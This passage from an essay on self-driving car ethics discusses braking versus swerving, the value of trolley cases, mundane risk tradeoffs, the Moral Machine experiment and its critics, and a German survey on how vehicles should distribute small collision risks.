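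Goodall and Davnall are therefore mostly describing different situations. A swerve can work well at high speed if the space next to the obstacle is empty. Davnall's dilemma assumes that something occupies that space, so a swerve replaces one crash with another, probably at a higher speed. But they disagree about a road that looks clear. Davnall would still have the car brake in a straight line, because the road may be slippery, there may be a hidden ditch, and the pedestrian may jump either way. That seems too cautious for a highway where the car has been tracking an empty lane beside it.

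Davnall replies that even if a large enough difference between the possible victims could justify swerving into one of them, the car would have to detect that difference. Its sensors can't reliably judge age, and the people at the front of a crowd may hide others behind them. Lin's example remains difficult because going straight endangers both people. Braking would at least reduce the impact speed and make the car's path easier to predict, but this is a weaker argument if the car could safely turn slightly.

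Davnall limits the result to situations that involve no other vehicle. If a heavy truck is approaching head-on, braking does little to reduce the force of the crash. If a tarpaulin blows into the road while a truck is tailgating the car, a full emergency stop may be more dangerous than hitting the tarpaulin. Davnall makes only a tentative case for braking in such situations. Goodall's main examples from 2014, the bus on the bridge and the truck approaching a stopped car, both involve other vehicles.

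In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, the engineer Chris Gerdes supports a similar reluctance to swerve on moral grounds. If somebody violates a duty of care toward the automated vehicle, the vehicle should resolve the conflict with that person without involving anyone else. For instance, it should not avoid a bicycle by leaving its lane and hitting a car that was obeying the law. This rule covers some of the multiple-vehicle cases that Davnall leaves open. It applies less well to Goodall's bridge case, because the bus driver may be at fault but the passengers are not.

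### What an imaginary case can teach

The claim that trolley cases are useless does not depend on how often they occur. De Freitas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* that the cases are too contrived for practical use, are an inappropriate method for deciding safety questions, and should not inform engineering or policy. An earlier version that Keeling quotes also states that the safety improvements people expect from automated vehicles are very unlikely to come from thinking about such dilemmas.

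A year later, De Freitas and colleagues (2021), in *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, proposed an alternative in which automated vehicles are tested on common sense as well as the rules of the road. People presume, rightly or wrongly, that a human who passes a driving test has enough common sense to behave ethically in situations the test didn't cover. They don't presume this of an automated vehicle, so its common sense needs to be tested. Like the dilemmas, the proposal uses difficult situations to learn about a driver from its behavior, but it substantially changes their premises. A vehicle might put safety first, road rules second and traffic flow third, while also recognizing when it may break a rule and by how much.

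Goodall's tunnel case could become a test of whether a car slows down as it passes a rock large enough to hide a child. A regulator would learn more about everyday safety from the result than from whether the car would hit the child or the tunnel wall. The moral question would still remain, because somebody must decide how much a car has to slow down to pass the test.

Keeling agrees that trolley cases won't make cars better at avoiding harm, but says that this was never their purpose. His defense begins with a comparison to the ideal gas law:

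$$PV = nRT$$

Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume, amount and temperature. The law assumes that gas particles take up no space and lose no energy when they collide. No such gas exists, but the law describes many real gases well. Keeling thinks a trolley case can likewise show how one feature of an action affects whether it is permissible. That feature may matter on a real road even if the imagined situation never occurs there.

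Keeling gives the example of a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd of pedestrians. If an automated vehicle brakes, the motorcyclist will hit and kill the pedestrians. If it accelerates into the motorcyclist, it will kill him but deflect the skid and save the crowd. Keeling presumes that the vehicle is morally permitted to brake, since requiring it to kill the motorcyclist would be too demanding. If so, the number of deaths is not all that matters, and there may be a moral difference between causing a death and allowing one.

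Keeling uses the example against De Freitas, Anthony and Alvarez, who wrote that a driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm. But they could accept his conclusion, because a driver's main safety goal need not be the only thing that matters morally. The example is a bigger problem for Goodall's severity formula. If severity measures only harm, one death scores lower than several, so under the formula the car should accelerate into the motorcyclist. Designers could add a penalty for actively causing harm, but they would first have to notice that the formula lacked one. The example helps them notice this even if no car ever faces that situation.

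One weakness of the gas comparison is that physicists can measure real gases to learn where the ideal law fails, but nobody can check a moral intuition that way. Peter Königs, a philosopher at Utrecht University, argues that trolley cases would give direct moral guidance on self-driving cars if people's intuitions tracked differences that matter, but he finds it more plausible that they do not. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, prefers to compare trolley cases with laboratory experiments rather than with models of the world. On that view, a lack of realistic detail is not a fault in itself, but Königs's doubt about the intuitions remains.

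Keeling would use trolley cases early on, when engineers, philosophers and others discuss what a design should take into account. He does not want cars to follow instructions taken from these cases. Some philosophers have designed algorithms that take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. Derek Leben's chooses the action that gives the worst-off person the best chance of survival. If one action gives two people survival chances of 90% and 20%, and another gives them 50% and 40%, it chooses the second. Keeling concedes that algorithms like this assume knowledge the car won't have and explicit rules that don't match how engineers build driving software.

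This concession amounts to largely accepting another of Himmelreich's worries, that trolley cases suit software with explicit principles better than neural networks that learn from data. The worry also applies to Goodall, whose risk management needs explicit magnitudes. Himmelreich also argues that trolley cases call for one person's moral answer, when people who disagree deeply need a political compromise. Keeling replies that laws against murder and theft rest partly on moral arguments and are still widely accepted. He adds that a compromise could itself be immoral.

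Himmelreich also worries that an answer to one trolley case may not apply when the people are different or the outcomes are uncertain, and that intuitions may be unreliable in situations far from ordinary experience. These are good reasons not to turn a single answer into a general instruction for cars. They are weaker objections to using a case as a counterexample, because one convincing exception is enough to show that a rule is incomplete.

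### Mundane situations

Himmelreich argues that mundane situations deserve more attention, such as approaching a crosswalk with a limited view or turning left across oncoming traffic. Human drivers judge by feel how much to slow down, but software needs more specific instructions. How much the vehicle should slow down may depend on the car behind, the neighborhood and the time of day. Copying human drivers could also copy their prejudices. Himmelreich cites research suggesting that drivers yield more readily in some places than in others and discriminate by age, race and income. Pedestrians might also behave differently around automated vehicles and exploit their caution.

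A human driver's habits make little difference overall, but every automated vehicle running the same software repeats the same behavior at every crosswalk. Goodall's arithmetic can be used for part of this problem, to weigh safety against mobility, meaning how efficiently traffic moves. If slowing down delays a car's only occupant by three seconds, then at the US values for 2015 it is worthwhile if it prevents at least one death in about 850 million approaches.

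Goodall's approach therefore already included mobility. *More Than Trolleys* discusses four common driving situations in which safety, mobility and legality can conflict and the car must decide how to distribute risk. Goodall intended them to help developers assess their vehicles and regulators write performance requirements. His purpose is thus close to that of the common-sense tests, and his position is closer to Himmelreich's than Himmelreich's remark about rarity suggests.

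Himmelreich says his proposal includes Goodall's risk management but extends beyond risk and safety. He treats mobility as a question for the whole traffic system, including whether passengers should be able to pay for faster driving. How a car accelerates also affects emissions and noise. If automated vehicles yield reliably, cities might give pedestrians priority everywhere and abandon crosswalks. Even pursuing safety can conflict with other interests, because manufacturers that share data to improve their driving may have to give up trade secrets or put users' privacy at risk.

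Himmelreich's legal example concerns an incentive that a car's designers might never discuss as ethics. American courts base damages partly on the income a victim's dependents have lost, so injuring a high earner can cost a manufacturer more. If a fatal crash would cost $5 million in a wealthy area and $1 million in a poor one, a company trying to keep its expected liability equal in both could accept five times the probability of a crash in the poor area. The value of a statistical life gives no reason to do this, because it is the same for everyone. Himmelreich does not show that any manufacturer has acted on this incentive.

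Driverless fleets have already had trouble in situations that didn't require choosing whom to harm. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department complained that driverless cars had blocked fire engines and driven into emergency scenes. Whatever caused the errors, the cars needed to recognize an emergency and keep out of responders' way.

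## The Moral Machine experiment

Engineers, regulators and courts can influence how an automated vehicle treats the people around it, but most of those people have no say. One way to give them a say is to ask them what a car should do when it can't avoid hurting someone. Psychologists had begun asking people this before Goodall published his 2016 paper.

### Approving of a car and buying it

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015), which *Science* published in 2016, describes six online surveys of US residents. The researchers recruited between 182 and 451 participants for each survey through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid them 25 cents each. Workers on the site do not necessarily represent the US population.

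In the first survey, 76% of participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, average approval was 23% when the sacrifice would save a single pedestrian. Participants in the third survey imagined a family member in the car with them. They still tended to rate the sacrifice as moral, but few wanted to buy a car that would make it. Their median likelihood of buying, on a 100-point scale, was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized casualties.

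The researchers call this a social dilemma because people want other people's cars to minimize casualties but are tempted to ride in cars that put their own passengers first. A law could remove the temptation, but participants disliked that idea too. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such regulation and 21 with it. If automated vehicles are safer than human drivers, a law that put buyers off could lead to more deaths than it prevented. The researchers cautioned that these answers came at the beginning of a public debate and might change.

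Goodall had raised the same difficulty in 2014, when he asked who would buy a car that might protect a stranger at the risk of the buyer's own family. In his 2016 paper, he cites the *Science* surveys and an earlier poll as evidence that people strongly disagree about how much risk a passenger should accept to protect pedestrians. This describes the *Science* surveys loosely, since participants considered certain deaths rather than degrees of risk, and most agreed about the case with ten pedestrians. The sharper conflict was between what people approved of and what they would buy.

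### Forty million decisions

The same three researchers then joined a larger team to study factors besides the number of victims. They opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by more than 2 million people in 233 countries, dependencies and territories.

Users see two pictures of the same imminent crash and click on the outcome they prefer. In one example, a car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill the man, woman and boy riding in it.

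Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve test the possible victims' species, number, age, sex, physical fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The software also randomly varies whether the car must swerve to spare a group, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These nine factors allow about 26 million possible dilemmas.

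For each factor, the researchers calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than the other. The difference for age was 0.49 in favor of the young. Since choosing between a young group and an old one means sparing one of them, the share of choices *p* that spared the young follows from

$$p - (1 - p) = 0.49, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 0.75$$

Users spared the young about three times in four. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and more lives over fewer. Users showed weaker but clear preferences for women over men, athletes over overweight people and executives over homeless people. They also spared dogs more readily than criminals. The researchers thought the preferences for pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course were too weak to matter much for policy.

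The team grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by how similar their answers were, and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some territories with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. People in the Southern cluster also had an unusually strong preference for sparing women and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. These comparisons use standardized scores, which measure how a country differs from the others, so a weaker preference for sparing humans doesn't mean that people there would rather save pets.

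Some differences between countries corresponded to economic and institutional conditions. People in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters more unequally, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more tolerant of jaywalkers. The researchers take these patterns as evidence that the data are reliable even though the participants were self-selected. They also warn that the sample may not represent any country's population and that policymakers should not treat the results as conclusive.

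### Why the researchers asked

Awad and colleagues argue that any agreement among ethicists on how cars should resolve dilemmas would be useless if the public rejected it and refused to use the cars. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, in *The Moral Psychology of AI and the Ethical Opt-Out Problem*, call this refusal the "ethical opt-out." They take no position on whether officials should follow public preferences or try to change them, but officials need to know those preferences in either case.

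In 2017, a German ethics commission issued rules for automated driving, one of which forbids distinguishing between possible victims by personal features such as age. This rule conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the survey, to spare the young. Awad and colleagues say a government that gives children no special status must be able to explain why, and should expect a backlash when a car sacrifices children. They do not conclude that Germany should change its rule.

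This argument is about what people will tolerate, whether or not they are right. But the Moral Machine didn't ask users whether they would refuse to buy or ride in a car that decided differently. The evidence that people would refuse comes mainly from the earlier surveys, which asked them to predict whether they would buy a product that wasn't yet available.

### How it relates to Goodall's position

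Goodall's 2016 paper appeared five months after the website opened and two years before the results, so it could not respond to them. In it, Goodall values trolley cases as a way to find out where people's intuitions agree and differ, which supports this kind of research in general. The second phase of his 2014 proposal goes further by having software learn from people's ratings of crashes.

Members of the Moral Machine team later built a similar system. In *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, Furey and Hill (2020) quote the team's description of how it learned from the choices of 1.3 million people and combined their preferences to decide new dilemmas. Goodall had warned that such a system could learn unintended morals from a narrow set of training scenarios. A system trained only on choices between two certain outcomes would learn little about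 braking, partial swerves or uncertain sensor readings.

Other researchers have applied the survey to AI systems. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) tests language models on the same nine factors while they adopt different personas. The results can be compared with the public's choices, but they do not show whether those choices are a good guide for cars.

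Goodall was wary of cars using several personal attributes. In 2014 he cited crash data showing that a woman is 28% more likely to die than a man of similar age in the same crash, along with the figures for age and drunkenness that he repeated in 2016. A car with facial recognition could estimate these attributes and adjust its severity scores. Goodall thought that many people "would probably find this disturbing," which is more a prediction about the public than an argument. He also wrote that decisions about a road user's exposure to risk should consider how vulnerable that person is. The Moral Machine results suggest that many people will use age and sex when the alternatives are otherwise similar.

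However, they may not use age the way Goodall had in mind. Suppose a car must hit either a 20-year-old, who would have a 10% chance of dying, or a 70-year-old, who would have a 30% chance. A car that minimized expected deaths would steer toward the younger person, whereas most Moral Machine users wanted to spare the young. To make the car steer toward the older person instead, designers would have to count the younger person's death as more than three times as bad as the older person's.

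They can't use the survey's figure of 0.49 to decide whether to do so. Goodall's calculation requires knowing how strongly people preferred to spare the young, and the figure measures only how often they did. If everyone thought a young person's death was just slightly worse, everyone would spare the young and the figure would reach its maximum of 1.

The survey also leaves out the uncertainty that Goodall considered central. In its scenarios, it is 100% certain whether the characters are children, adults or pets, and whether they will live or die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that this is technologically unrealistic, but say that it kept the project manageable.

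### Criticisms of the survey

The philosopher John Harris objects to using surveys like this one. As Nyholm summarizes his argument, a society should settle questions of life and death through careful moral and legal deliberation, not through gut reactions to cartoon-like pictures. Harris also rejects letting a car select people to be hit, which he likens to punishing them or condemning them to death. Awad and colleagues partly agree with the first objection. They write that public preferences should not necessarily decide policy, and they hope governments will hold inclusive consultations. Harris's call for deliberation fits Goodall's 2014 proposal that developers, lawyers, transportation engineers and ethicists should agree on open standards for how cars crash. His second objection is harder to apply to ordinary driving, because even a car that never selects a victim must choose a position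 in its lane.

Another objection is that the Moral Machine gave users no explicit option to treat everyone equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (2020), the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people prefer cars to do this when a survey offers the option. Moral Machine users could ignore personal attributes by following a simple rule, such as always letting the car go straight. But someone who sees a girl on one side and an old man on the other may not think of this, and may save the girl while still believing that cars should ignore age. A regulator deciding whether software should consider age at all needs to know whether people want it to before the Moral Machine's ranking is of any use.

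Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, also found that adding time pressure and a third option to a survey of this kind changed the results. They question whether findings from the simpler surveys can be generalized.

Furey and Hill accuse the project of helping to create the social dilemma it was meant to solve. They argue that its cases mostly prompt people to count lives, while other trolley cases prompt different judgments. Most people object to the push in the footbridge case, and think it permissible to refuse to kill one's own children to save five strangers. Furey and Hill also ask whether a car that must hit one of two vehicles should choose the one whose passenger is wearing a seat belt. That would probably save a life, but it seems immoral, much like Goodall's example of the motorcyclist with a helmet. If morality doesn't only mean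 saving the most lives, a car that people would buy may also be a moral one. Furey and Hill conclude that the project has made people needlessly wary of automated vehicles, and that the resulting delay will lead to deaths.

Furey and Hill's examples show that counting lives is an incomplete rule, but their claim that the dilemma is not genuine is less convincing. In the third of the 2015 surveys, people who imagined a relative in the car still tended to call the sacrifice moral but didn't want to buy the car. Furey and Hill offer no purchasing data against this. They also don't measure how far the project changed attitudes to automated vehicles, although they point out that it ranked at or near the top of Google results on the subject.

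The researchers were also concerned about public acceptance. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, in *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles*, cite a 2017 poll in which 78% of Americans said they feared riding in an automated vehicle. They suggest telling people how much safer passengers would be overall, so that a small disadvantage relative to other road users doesn't dominate their thinking.

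### Bull bars and lane positions

In the same article, Shariff and colleagues accept that most of a car's ethical decisions will be "probabilistic tradeoffs in small-risk manoeuvres," which is close to Goodall's view. Their defense of trolley cases builds on this point. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan present that defense in a 2019 article, *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*, and restate it in their chapter on the ethical opt-out.

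Many regulators banned bull bars, metal frames on the front of vehicles, because they did disproportionate harm to pedestrians and people in other vehicles. Over many crashes, the design moved harm from one group to another, even though no driver who fitted one was choosing to kill a particular pedestrian. Software can shift harm in the same way. Bonnefon and colleagues imagine one car model whose crashes kill two pedestrians for every passenger, and another whose crashes kill seven. They ask whether society would accept the difference, whether buyers would prefer the second car, and whether regulators should step in.

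Goodall's example of a car that keeps closer to a small car than to a truck works in the same way, and Bonnefon and colleagues cite his 2014 work when they explain how maneuvers shift risk. Both examples depend on adding up tiny risks over millions of miles. In Goodall's example, the car's position makes the road safer overall, so the only complaint is about who bears the remaining risk. The ratios in the other example don't determine the total number of deaths. If the first model killed 10 passengers and 20 pedestrians over a given distance, and the second killed 2 passengers and 14 pedestrians, the second would be safer for both groups despite its worse ratio.

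Goodall uses his example to move the discussion away from trolley cases, while Bonnefon and colleagues think trolley cases let the public see a tradeoff that would otherwise be hidden in software and statistics. Trolley cases can do this only if people judge many small risks the same way they judge one certain death. Goodall had reason to doubt that they do, since he thought the value placed on a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

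### A survey that replaces certainty with risk

Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl directly tested people's judgments about small risks in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, a 2022 preprint published in 2024. Participants in Germany saw an automated vehicle driving between two other road users and could move it left or right through 99 positions. A collision was very unlikely but would kill everyone involved. Its probability was lowest in the middle position and rose as the vehicle moved closer to either neighbor. Each participant judged one of 29 situations, which differed in how many people were in the neighboring vehicles, whether one neighbor was a cyclist, and whether the participant was riding in the automated vehicle.

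When each neighboring car held one person and the automated vehicle was empty, participants placed the automated vehicle almost exactly in the middle. When the numbers differed, they tended to move it toward the car with fewer people. By the study's estimates, going from equal numbers to five people in one car and one in the other shifted an empty vehicle by about 9 positions. The shift was about 8 when participants imagined themselves inside, and the difference between these trends was not statistically significant. Participants gave cyclists slightly more room than a car with one passenger, though with one person on each side the difference was too small to rule out chance.

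A hypothetical example shows why someone might give up the safest position. In the middle, the automated vehicle has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting each car. Moving toward the car with one person raises the chance of hitting it to 1.5 in a million and lowers the chance of hitting the car with five people to 0.7 in a million. The total chance of a collision rises from 2 to 2.2 in a million, but if the automated vehicle is empty, expected deaths fall from 6 to 5 per million trips. The vehicle would move under Goodall's formula, but not under a rule of avoiding collisions. A passenger in the automated vehicle would bear a 10% higher risk of death for the benefit of strangers.

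Krügel and Uhl infer that people are more altruistic about risks than about certain deaths, so the social dilemma may be less severe in ordinary traffic. Their data only partly support this, because they asked where the vehicle should drive. That question is closer to the earlier surveys' question about morality than to the one about buying, and people had given altruistic answers to the moral question even when death was certain. To show that the gap between moral judgments and buying preferences had narrowed, researchers would have to ask people which of these cars they would buy.

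The sample is another limitation. It was representative at first, but only 1,807 of the 4,104 participants answered both comprehension questions correctly and entered the study. They may differ from the wider German public, and the number excluded suggests that questions about risk are harder to ask than the Moral Machine's. A follow-up check found that those who remained did understand the task, with 50 of 57 participants correctly identifying the picture in which they would be least likely to have an accident.
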